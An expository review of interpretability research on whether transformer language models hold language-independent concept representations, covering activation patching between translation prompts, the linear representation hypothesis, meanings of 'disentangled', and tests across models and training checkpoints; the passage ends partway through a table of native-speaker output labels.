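# Language-independent concepts in transformers, and tasks as shared low-dimensional concepts

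## Residual streams, concept directions and what disentangled means

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. It turns the text into a prediction by computing with long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what those numbers represent.

One question is whether a model that processes the English word "cat" and the French word "chat" arrives at one internal representation of the animal or keeps a separate one for each language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) examined this by moving internal vectors between translation prompts. On the related question of tasks, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the tasks of one family differ along a few shared dimensions, and that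 a model learning from examples in its prompt estimates a position along them. The paper cited findings of "disentangled" and "language-agnostic" concepts in transformers as related evidence. Both adjectives have several meanings in this literature, and an experiment that establishes one meaning may not settle whether the others apply.

### The residual stream

The model holds one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token position. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries. An embedding layer supplies the starting values, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of Dumas and colleagues, layer j performs this step at position i:

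hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + fⱼ(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here h is the vector and fⱼ stands for the layer's operations. These are typically an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a linear map turns it into scores, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are the prediction.

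Since each layer adds to the vector, whatever an early layer writes stays available unless a later layer cancels it. In the formula, position i receives input only from itself and earlier positions. The last token of a word is therefore the first position where the model can hold the meaning of the whole word. The model also has to produce its answer from the last token of the prompt.

### Directions, subspaces and angles

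A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Moving the point along a *direction* changes many of its entries in fixed proportions. A *concept* is a variable that the model's computation may depend on, such as the meaning of a word, a country or a relation, regardless of the words used to express it. If a concept varies along a single direction, that direction is its *concept direction*. A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. A line has one dimension and a plane has two.

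Projection splits a vector into a part inside a subspace and a part outside it. In three dimensions, if the subspace is the plane of the first two axes, the vector (3, 4, 5) splits into its projection (3, 4, 0) and the remainder (0, 0, 5). The remainder lies in the *orthogonal complement*, which contains every vector at right angles to the subspace. More generally, if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then a vector h has coordinates Uᵀh within the subspace, its projection is UUᵀh, and the remainder is h − UUᵀh.

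*Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude (one divided by the square root of 4,096). Because most pairs of directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, finding one such pair proves little.

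### The linear representation hypothesis

Informally, the linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that the name covers at least three claims. On the subspace reading, the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" lies along the same line as the difference between "queen" and "king". On the measurement reading, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the vector's entries) can predict the value of the concept. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

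They define a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable in this sense because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one cannot make both changes to a word at once.

Park and colleagues proved that a particular choice of inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles, unifies the three readings. An inner product has to be chosen because training does not determine one. The probability of a next word depends on the dot product between a context vector λ and an output vector γ for that word. Replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angles between concept directions. Park and colleagues therefore looked for an inner product under which separable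 concepts are perpendicular, and estimated it from the covariance of the output vectors.

They then tested 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, four of them language pairs such as English-to-French. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, word pairs that differ only in the concept lined up with a common direction far better than random pairs did. As an illustration, they added the male-to-female vector to the representation of "Long live the". Lower-case "queen" rose from fourth to first among the predicted words, and when they added enough of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five.

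These results support work on a network's middle layers less than authors often assume. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory covers only the last layer before the output, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. It also reports the objection that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, which weakens the evidence from separable concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that a displacement and a probe are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Under a change of coordinates A, the displacement v becomes Av and the probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Comparing the two by cosine assumes an inner product that the hypothesis does not supply.

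### Concepts that need more than one direction

A strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept has a single direction, is false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and do the same with the months of the year. They count a feature as genuinely multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test, because a model might store them as two independent numbers.

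Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. They located the circle within the five directions of greatest variation, moved the representation to the point for another day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire vector. They still regard such features as linear in one respect, because the features lie within a low-dimensional subspace.

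It is less clear what the points between two days mean. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the weekday vector of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at layer 2 in equal steps. The later layers responded little to steps near each of the seven days and strongly to steps in between, as one would expect if the days were seven separate states. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Still, when a smooth shape is fitted through a handful of tasks or concepts, some positions on it may not be meaningful values.

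### In-context learning and activation patching

A model does *in-context learning* when it performs a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. The translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues are a simple case. Five lines each pair a word with its translation, such as "computer" with "ordinateur", and a sixth gives "cloud" and leaves the French blank. The model has to infer from the prompt both what to translate and into which language.

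*Activation patching* tests what a vector in such a run contributes to the answer. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and on a target prompt, copies a vector from the source run into the target run, lets the remaining layers finish and looks at the output. Suppose the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The experimenter copies the vector at the last token after some layer. The possible answers have different meanings:

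| Answer after the patch | What the copied vector brought with it |
|---|---|
| "lemon" in Chinese | neither the source concept nor the source's output language |
| "lemon" in Italian | the output language only |
| "book" in Chinese | the concept only |
| "book" in Italian | both |

Repeating the patch at each layer shows where each piece of information enters the residual stream at that position. A copied vector is called a *task vector* if it makes the model perform a task that the target prompt does not show. An experimenter can also copy only the part inside a subspace, replacing UUᵀh in the target run with the same component from the source run. However, these partial patches can change the model's output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

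Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe, because a successful probe shows only that the vector correlates with a variable, and the rest of the network may ignore that information. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation from its *use*. GPT-2, for example, has the circle of weekdays, yet Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, when random guessing would solve about 7.

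Engels and colleagues saw that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday's vector towards its neighbours on the circle, and suggested that the model represents times of day continuously between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but found that pushing the vector halfway to the next day along the circle moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the early-to-late difference, but outside the plane of the circle, moved it by one to two hours. The angle on the circle therefore varied with the time of day, but the model's predictions of the hour did not depend on it.

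### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Researchers use different criteria for calling two variables disentangled. The most demanding is *independent control*, which requires an intervention on the representation to change one variable and leave the other unchanged, as judged from the output. For example, a patch would meet this criterion if it changed the output language to Italian but kept the concept "lemon".

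*Orthogonality* is a geometric property. Dumas and colleagues describe a representation of concept C in language ℓ as a sum z_C + z_ℓ, where the concept part lies in a subspace and the language part lies in its orthogonal complement. One could then replace either part without changing the other. Outside translation, Gupta and colleagues found that the plane of the weekday circle is nearly orthogonal to the main direction along which clock time varies, with a measured angle of 88 degrees.

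*Clustering* asks for less. It requires only that representations of the same concept lie close together, whatever the language, and that different concepts lie further apart. A plot or a table of distances is enough to show it, and it can hold without orthogonality. Consider four invented points in a plane:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| DOG | (10, 0) | (10.6, 0.8) |

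The two versions of each word are 1 unit apart, and words for different animals are at least 9.4 units apart, so the points cluster by concept. But the step from English to French is (0.6, 0.8) and the step from CAT to DOG is (10, 0), so the angle between them is about 53 degrees (cosine 0.6). Suppose an experimenter treats the horizontal axis as the concept subspace and copies the horizontal coordinate of English DOG into French CAT. The result is (10, 0.8), which misses French DOG by 0.6, more than half the length of the language step, because the horizontal coordinate also encodes part of the difference between the languages.

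Independent control is still possible despite this failure, because adding the full step (10, 0) to French CAT gives exactly French DOG. But clustering does not guarantee independent control. If French added (0, 1) to CAT and (0, −1) to DOG, the clusters would be just as tight, but the step that turns English CAT into French CAT would move English DOG to (10, 1) instead of to French DOG at (10, −1). Tight clusters are therefore weak evidence that a model handles two variables separately, and a claim about the model's computation needs an intervention to support it.

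### Three meanings of "language-agnostic"

In the strictest sense, a representation is language-agnostic if the model produces the same vector for a concept in every language. CAT in the table does not meet this definition because its English and French vectors differ.

A weaker claim is that the vectors have a *shared part plus a language part*, as in the sum z_C + z_ℓ. The vectors in the table fit this description. The shared part can be hard to see when the other part is large. The weekday experiments show this with context instead of language. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that end in a weekday and found that the vectors for any one day were widely scattered, with a spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. They then put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, which removed what the excerpt had added to all of them.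 The spread fell to 0.23 times the radius. The raw vectors for "cat" and "chat" could likewise have low similarity and still share a component, which is one reason Dumas and colleagues tested averages over several languages.

The last sense is functional, meaning that a vector from a run in one language is *usable in a run in another*. Patching experiments test this directly. Identical vectors would pass automatically, but passing does not show that the vectors are identical, because later layers may overwrite a leftover trace of the source language or work despite it. Concluding that the languages share a vector, or part of one, requires a further inference.

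### Why the variables cannot be read off the data alone

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that an algorithm cannot, in general, discover the separate variables behind data without being told what they are. Suppose that two independent quantities a and b, each with a standard normal distribution, generate some data. Define c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. These are also independent and standard normal, and a generator that starts from c and d can produce exactly the same data, so the data cannot be used to tell which pair produced them. But changing a alone changes both c and d, so a representation that separates one pair mixes up the other. The theorem covers any number of independent factors above one, as Locatello (2021) explains in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine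 Learning*.

The longer version of the work, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), limits the conclusion. Real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, but the method then relies on assumptions about both the model and the data, and researchers should state those assumptions. In experiments, Locatello and colleagues could not identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. Greater disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task, which counts against assuming that separating concepts is enough to make learning more efficient.

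Translation supplies some of the missing information. "Cat" and "chat" have roughly the same meaning in different languages, while "cat" and "dog" have different meanings in the same language. An experimenter who builds prompts from such pairs has decided in advance to look for two variables, language and meaning.

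## Swapping words and languages inside translation prompts

Dumas and colleagues patched vectors between translation prompts that differ in the word to translate, the source language and the target language. They did most of the work on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

### The prompts and the score

In a German-to-Italian prompt, each of the five solved lines has the form `Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"`, and the last line stops at the quotation mark that opens the Italian word. That quotation mark is the final token, so the next token the model predicts is the start of the answer.

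A concept often has several correct translations. In French, SHOP can be "commerce", "magasin" or "boutique". Dumas and colleagues took every translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of their first tokens, such as "nu" for "nuage" (CLOUD in French). They write the total as P(C^ℓ), the probability of concept C in language ℓ. They excluded any pair of prompts in which two tracked answers began with the same token, because the score could not distinguish those answers. The concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English.

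### The output language comes before the word

The first experiment used source prompts from German to Italian and target prompts from French to Chinese, as in the earlier example with BOOK ("libro") and LEMON (柠檬). Dumas and colleagues patched the final token at one layer at a time and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | In the example |
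|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | target concept in the target language | 柠檬 (LEMON in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | target concept in the source language | "limone" (LEMON in Italian) |
| 16–31 | source concept in the source language | "libro" (BOOK in Italian) |

Layer 16 appears twice because the last change is gradual. Information about the concept seems to reach the final token over roughly layers 16 to 20.

The copied vector specifies the output language at an earlier layer than it specifies the concept. A patch replaces only one vector, so later layers can still use the target prompt at every other position. When the patch is at layer 13, the answer is LEMON in Italian. The copied vector must therefore already have specified Italian, and the later layers did not restore Chinese from the target prompt's examples. But they must have taken the concept from the French word in the target prompt. From about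 layer 16 onwards, the copied vector also contains BOOK, and the later layers no longer replace it. If the concept had arrived first, patching at some layers would have produced BOOK in Chinese, which Dumas and colleagues did not observe in this experiment.

The lack of any effect before layer 12 could mean that the early vectors contain nothing about the task or that later layers overwrite what they contain. Dumas and colleagues tested this using source prompts that had the same format but contained random words in random languages, so no output language could be inferred. Copying vectors from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy, so the target run did not depend on any information about the translation from the final token at those layers.

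The early vectors were only partly interchangeable, however. When the source prompt was only an empty line ending in a quotation mark, accuracy fell from layer 4 onwards. When the random prompts used "@" instead of quotation marks, accuracy fell in the first few layers but changed little at layers 5 to 11. Shuffling the characters of those prompts made the right answer very unlikely. Dumas and colleagues infer that the early vector marks where the answer belongs, whatever symbol the prompt uses to show this.

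A separate check supports the estimate of the layer at which the concept appears. The researchers copied the source vector into a prompt whose examples repeat a word, such as "king king", which leads the model to write out whatever word the vector contains. The source concept became readable from layer 16.

The middle range is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Their peak probability for "limone"-type answers was lower, which suggests that they compute the language and the concept in layers that overlap more. In slides from a student project, *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, Sándor (2025) reports the same three stages in Llama 3.1 8B with Russian in place of Chinese.

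The confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty. They treat the 200 pairs as independent, but the pairs use only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts, so the same words recur many times.

### Changing the word but keeping the language

Dumas and colleagues obtained BOOK in Chinese by moving the patch to an earlier position. They took the vector at the last token of the German word for "book" and placed it at the last token of the French word for "lemon". They did this at layer j and every later layer, because information about the word accumulates at its last token over several layers. The answer was BOOK in Chinese, with very high probability, when j was between 0 and 15. For later starting layers, the answer returned to LEMON in Chinese because the final token had already received the French word's meaning.

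Together, the two experiments satisfy the criterion of independent control, because one patch changes the output language without changing the concept and the other does the reverse. But neither patch separates two variables in the same vector. At layer 13, the final token's vector specifies a language but does not yet contain the word. The vector at the French word's position contains the concept, while the output language comes from the final token. The model could therefore keep the two variables apart by storing them at different positions and layers, even without separate subspaces for them.

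A translation prompt has an input language, in which the word appears, and an output language, in which the model should answer. The vector for "Buch" might represent the concept BOOK, or it might represent a German word that later layers have to convert into the output language. The patching results so far are consistent with both.

### Two hypotheses and the averaging test

Dumas and colleagues state two hypotheses. Under H1, the model represents the concept independently of language. It determines the output language, then the concept, and then converts the concept into a word in the output language. Under H2, the representation of a concept is always entangled with its language. The model determines the output language, the input language and the language-specific version of the concept, and then translates from the input language to the output language.

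H1 requires one decoding mechanism for each output language, while H2 requires a translation mechanism for each ordered pair of input and output languages. For ten languages, that is 10 mechanisms under H1 and 90 under H2.

If the vector for a word is the sum z_C + z_ℓ, the average over k input languages is

(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_ℓᵢ) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓᵢ

The concept part is the same in every term, so averaging preserves it and mixes only the language parts. If H2 is true, there may be no common part, and the average may not correspond to any concept.

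An invented two-dimensional example shows the difference. In the entangled case, one axis represents BOOK in French and LEMON in Chinese, while the other represents LEMON in French and BOOK in Chinese. In the independent case, the horizontal axis represents the concept and the vertical axis represents the language.

| | French | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK, entangled | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
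| LEMON, entangled | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| BOOK, independent | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| LEMON, independent | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |

In the entangled case, each vector identifies its concept if the language is known, but both concepts average to (1, 1), so the averages can't be used to tell them apart. In the independent case, the averages differ by the full distance between the two concepts. The language parts cancel here, but they don't need to. If both languages had a vertical coordinate of 1, the averages would be (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which are just as easy to tell apart.

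### What happened when they averaged

Five source prompts translated the same concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. At each layer, Dumas and colleagues averaged the five vectors at the last token of the word being translated. They placed these averages at the last token of the French word in a French-to-Chinese prompt.

The model was more likely to output the source concept in Chinese when the vector was averaged across languages than when it came from a single German prompt. H1 predicts that averaging does no harm, but does not by itself predict an improvement. Dumas and colleagues compare the improvement to a majority vote. The model may derive the concept more reliably from the word in some languages than in others, and the average would combine the good cases. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which applies the same kind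 of patching to a model during training, examines the errors behind such gains.

The gain from averaging depended on varying the languages, not just the examples. The vector for "Buch" contains traces of the five examples that precede it, and averaging over different examples could help by removing them. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that had the same final word but different examples. This did not raise the probability of the right answer.

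They reported the same improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. The effect is therefore not limited to one model or mixture of training data.

The choice of languages weakens the main comparison, because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. A fifth of the average therefore came from a run in which the word to translate was the answer itself, whereas the single-prompt comparison used only a German word. That Chinese vector could have helped the model even if it has no representation common to all five languages. The control with fixed languages does not rule this out, because its prompts contained no Chinese.

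### Writing definitions from an averaged vector

A translation score depends on one token, so an averaged vector might be good enough to start the right word but still represent the concept poorly. Dumas and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could write a whole definition from such a vector. The target prompt gave several words with their definitions, such as "apple" followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a new word. They replaced the vectors at the last token of that word, in all layers, with averages for a different concept. Some averages came from translation prompts and others from definition prompts in several languages.

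To score a definition, they used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, and compared the result with the mean vector for BabelNet's own definitions of the concept. Four baselines give the scores some meaning:

- a definition taken at random from BabelNet;
- a definition that the model wrote when the prompt contained the word in the prompt's own language;
- a definition that it wrote when the prompt contained the word in a foreign language;
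- the word itself, repeated in place of a definition.

Definitions from patched vectors scored about as well as those from ordinary prompting, or better, and averaging the vectors over several languages improved the scores slightly. Whether the averaged vectors came from translation prompts or definition prompts made little difference. Dumas and colleagues saw the same trends in Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

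The English version of this experiment avoids the problem with Chinese in the translation test. Its translation prompts had input words in German, Dutch, Chinese and Russian, and its definition prompts were in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean. No English word went into either average, but the model could still describe the concept in English. The French version is less informative about input languages, because all its translation prompts had English input words.

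The similarity score measures closeness of topic more directly than it measures accuracy. The baseline that repeats the word shows how high a text can score by naming the concept without explaining it. Dumas and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted the BabelNet definitions, but gave this measure less weight because it was more sensitive to wording.

### Entangled representations that would survive averaging

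The averaging argument is strongest against the version of H2 in the two-dimensional example, where the languages use the same axes in conflicting ways. In an earlier workshop version, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) illustrate H2 with concept vectors that differ between languages and conclude that their mean would be harder to interpret, but this depends on how the vectors differ.

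Suppose that German and Russian use separate axes, in four dimensions:

| | German | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| LEMON | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The German and Russian vectors for BOOK have a cosine similarity of 0, but the average for BOOK still differs from the average for LEMON. In a model with separate German-to-Chinese and Russian-to-Chinese mechanisms, the average for BOOK would give each mechanism its usual input at half strength, and both would favour the same Chinese word. Averaging over languages could then produce something like a majority vote without any shared concept representation. A model with thousands of dimensions has room for this, though it would need a mechanism for every pair of languages.

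Representations that partly entangle concept and language could also pass the averaging test. Suppose that BOOK and LEMON are (2, 0) and (0, 2) in French, and that Chinese rotates both vectors by about 37 degrees, to (1.6, 1.2) and (−1.2, 1.6). The averages across the two languages are (1.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1.8), which are still at right angles. But the step from French to Chinese is (−0.4, 1.2) for BOOK and (−1.2, −0.4) for LEMON, so no single language vector can be added to every French word to make it Chinese, and the decomposition z_C + z_ℓ is false.

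The averaging result is evidence against strong interference between languages and fits H1 well, but it does not establish that the shared part is neutral between languages, or that concept and language occupy perpendicular subspaces. A model that converted every word into English before translating it might also pass this test, since the five vectors would share an English concept.

### From whole vectors to parts of vectors

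Dumas and colleagues replaced whole vectors, or whole averages of vectors, in every experiment. They did not estimate the subspace in which the concept part would lie, or replace only that part of a vector. Their results therefore do not establish the dimension of the concept space or the direction of any individual concept.

Sándor took a step towards separating language from concept by averaging final-token vectors. Averaging over many concepts with one output language gave a language vector, and averaging over many languages with one concept gave a concept vector. Subtracting one language vector and adding another changed the output language, and the same arithmetic changed the concept. Addition, unlike replacement, keeps the rest of the vector, so he could make both changes in one run, and he reports that this worked. He then looked for subspaces with singular value decomposition, which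 finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The first direction was strong, but several others were also prominent, and he found no clear subspace. This negative result is weak evidence because it comes from a student project with 123 concepts and 13 languages, but it does show that successful addition doesn't by itself establish a low-dimensional subspace.

There is better evidence that a single direction can produce one language change. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied prompts for translating whole sentences in Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the final-token vector from the good run into the bad one. When the good run translated into English, adding one fixed vector, the average good state minus the average bad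 state, reproduced the switch to English. The same vector worked for every sentence in a given pair of translation directions. This isolates a direction for switching to English, but not a direction for any concept.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) divided the model by attention head instead. Each attention step contains several heads, and each head transfers its own information between positions. They corrupted five-example prompts in two ways. In one version, the example translations were correct but in mixed languages, so the output language was unclear. In the other, the translations were replaced with random sentences in the right language but with a different meaning. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct next token rose.

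Mostly different attention heads mattered for the two kinds of damage. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning shared about 23% of their members, a Jaccard index (intersection over union) of 0.13. That is more overlap than two random sets of that size would have, which is about 5%. Adding the average outputs of roughly 1% of the heads of each kind to a prompt with no instruction or examples gave translations comparable to those from an explicit instruction. When the language heads were removed, the model could no longer write in the correct language.

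Lasnier and colleagues thus extend the separation from single words to sentences, across 20 translation directions. But their meaning heads represent the requirement that the output mean the same as the input, which is a property of the task rather than the meaning of a particular sentence. The vectors these heads contribute could be moved from one translation direction to another with little loss. This is more direct evidence for a language-independent task of translating than for a language-independent concept of a book.

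### Simple words

The translation experiments use concepts that most languages name with an ordinary word, such as BOOK and LEMON. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. They also mention concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. An average over languages is hard to define for such a word, because other languages may have only a description for it.

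Picturable nouns are also a favourable case for a shared representation. The experimenter needs words with the same meaning in every language, and choosing close translations excludes many of the words for which language and meaning would be most likely to interact. The results may not extend to words whose range of meanings differs between languages or whose sense depends on the rest of the sentence.

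### The order in factual recall

The layer ranges, in which language reaches the final token before content, may not describe a general sequence in multilingual models. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found a different sequence when models completed factual statements. They divided each fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "The capital of France is", France is the subject, capital-of is the relation, and Paris is the object. They tested XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), which have the same general design as Llama, and used only facts that a model had completed correctly.

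In each experiment they copied the final-token vector from an English prompt into another prompt. Three pairings make it possible to see which parts of the fact the vector contains:

| Copied from | Copied into | Informative answer | Content of the copied vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | the relation, but not yet the object |
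| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París" | the relation, but not yet the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in its English spelling | the relation and the output language, but not yet the object |

All three kinds of answer occurred frequently in XGLM and EuroLLM. In the middle layers, the vector made the model look up a capital, but the answer stayed in the language of the prompt where the vector was inserted. In slightly later layers, the vector also made the model answer in English. It carried the object itself only in layers after those. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the relation reaches the final token before the output language does.

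Fierro and colleagues present this order as a contrast with the translation result, and Dumas and colleagues also describe it as the opposite of theirs. The contrast depends on what counts as content. In a translation prompt, the content is the word to produce, which arrives after the language. The corresponding item in a factual prompt is the object, which also arrives after the language. Fierro and colleagues looked for cases where the English prompt's object appeared in the other prompt's language, as it would if the object came first, and found few when the two prompts shared a relation. The relation, which specifies what to look up, arrives before the language. Nothing equivalent varies in the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues, since every prompt asks for a translation. The findings are compatible if a model first establishes the operation, then the language of the answer,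 and then the answer.

The sequence also depends on the architecture. Fierro and colleagues tested mT5, which has an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that generates the output. In mT5, the relation and the output language reached the final token at about the same layers, 15 to 21 for the relation and 15 to 19 for the language. The model rarely produced an answer that combined the relation from one prompt with the language of the other. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the decoder can access the finished input representations at every layer, so it does not need to collect the relation and the language in stages. They leave open whether the two are entangled in mT5.

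Sentence translation complicates the order further. Qian and Scherrer compared the vector from the matching sentence with one from an unrelated sentence in Gemma-3-4B. At layer 16, both vectors were equally effective at switching the output to English, so the effect did not depend on content. At layer 17, the matching vector began to improve the translation, while the unrelated one made it worse. In a reading-comprehension task, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17 with the matching vector, but stayed near the chance level of 0.25 with the unrelated one. When the choice was between related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, a patch first took effect at about layer 24 and changed the language of only a small share of outputs.

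The same order appeared in two other models:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

In Llama-3.1-8B the changes were gradual, so the first two stages are less distinct. Qian and Scherrer also caution that patching the final token cannot show where the model performs a computation. A late or weak effect may mean that the model still gets the target language from other positions after the patch.

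Qian and Scherrer's results need not contradict the Llama 2 experiment, in which the copied vector carried Italian into a Chinese run. They found that widely used languages in the Latin alphabet took effect early, close to English, and Italian may behave the same way. But the layer ranges for Italian and Chinese may not hold for other languages. The output language may be determined before the content if it is a common one, and after the content if it is less common.

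## The same test during training and between separately trained models

Dumas and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether a model first learns separate concepts for each language and merges them later. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues examined this in *When Meanings Meet* by repeating the averaging test on 26 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters.

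### Concept patching at 26 checkpoints

English made up half of EuroLLM's training data for most of the run. French and Spanish each contributed about 6%, Chinese 3–4%, Russian and Polish 2–3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. The tests also included Cantonese, Swahili and Welsh, which were not in the training data.

In one example, the target prompt gives the French word "triomphe" and leaves the English translation blank. The researchers averaged vectors for CURTAIN from translation prompts such as Finnish to Polish and Russian to Finnish, and patched the averages in at "triomphe" from layer 10 onwards. The patch succeeded if the model wrote "curtain".

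The source prompts never used English or either language of the target prompt. This largely removes the problem in the earlier averaging test, where Chinese was both an input language and the language of the answer. The results for Chinese answers are still less clean than those for English and Russian, because the average included Cantonese, which often writes a noun with the same characters as Chinese.

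The test used 256 pairs of prompts, built from 398 nouns with human translations. Körner and colleagues scored the whole word instead of its first token, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. They compared four ways of getting the model to produce the source concept:

- ordinary translation, with no patch;
- the average over many language pairs (42 of them when the target prompt was French to English);
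- a vector from a prompt in which the model only had to copy an English word;
- a vector from a single prompt in the same two languages as the target prompt.

### When the shared concepts appear

For most language pairs, the averaged vectors worked about as well as ordinary translation or better throughout training. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total. But many outputs from the earliest checkpoints were gibberish, so equal accuracy there means little. The results indicate that shared concepts develop along with the ability to translate, but they don't show exactly when this begins.

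Vectors from English copying prompts can be used to test whether the model learns separate concepts for each language before it learns shared ones. If the model began with concepts that worked only in English, these vectors would produce English answers long before averages over other languages could. The English vectors did work best at first for English answers, but the averages were not far behind. For Chinese or Russian answers, the averages did as well as the English vectors or better. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concept spaces do not strongly precede the shared one.

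Patching helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. Accuracy in Chinese and Russian never rose above that of ordinary translation from English, which suggests that a better concept vector cannot make up for difficulty in producing the word. The input language mattered much less, because the patch replaces the vector for the input word. Swahili was a partial exception, as its accuracy fluctuated a good deal between checkpoints.

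Patching worked less well for rare words. For the least frequent concepts, it gave more wrong answers than ordinary translation when the input was French or Spanish. Körner and colleagues suggest this is because the languages are poorly aligned on such words, while the model already translates them fairly well from French and Spanish.

Ordinary translation improved in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. At that point the developers introduced texts translated between many languages, whereas earlier parallel texts had mostly paired one language with English. Körner and colleagues think this helped align the languages. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

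### What native speakers found in the outputs

Automatic scoring counts every answer that differs from the expected word as equally wrong, so native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian labelled the outputs produced with averaged vectors. They labelled all 256 items for English and Chinese and 111 for Russian.

| Label | Expected word | Output |
|---|---|---|
| exact match (assigned automatically) | poverty | poverty |
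| synonym | outlander | foreigner |
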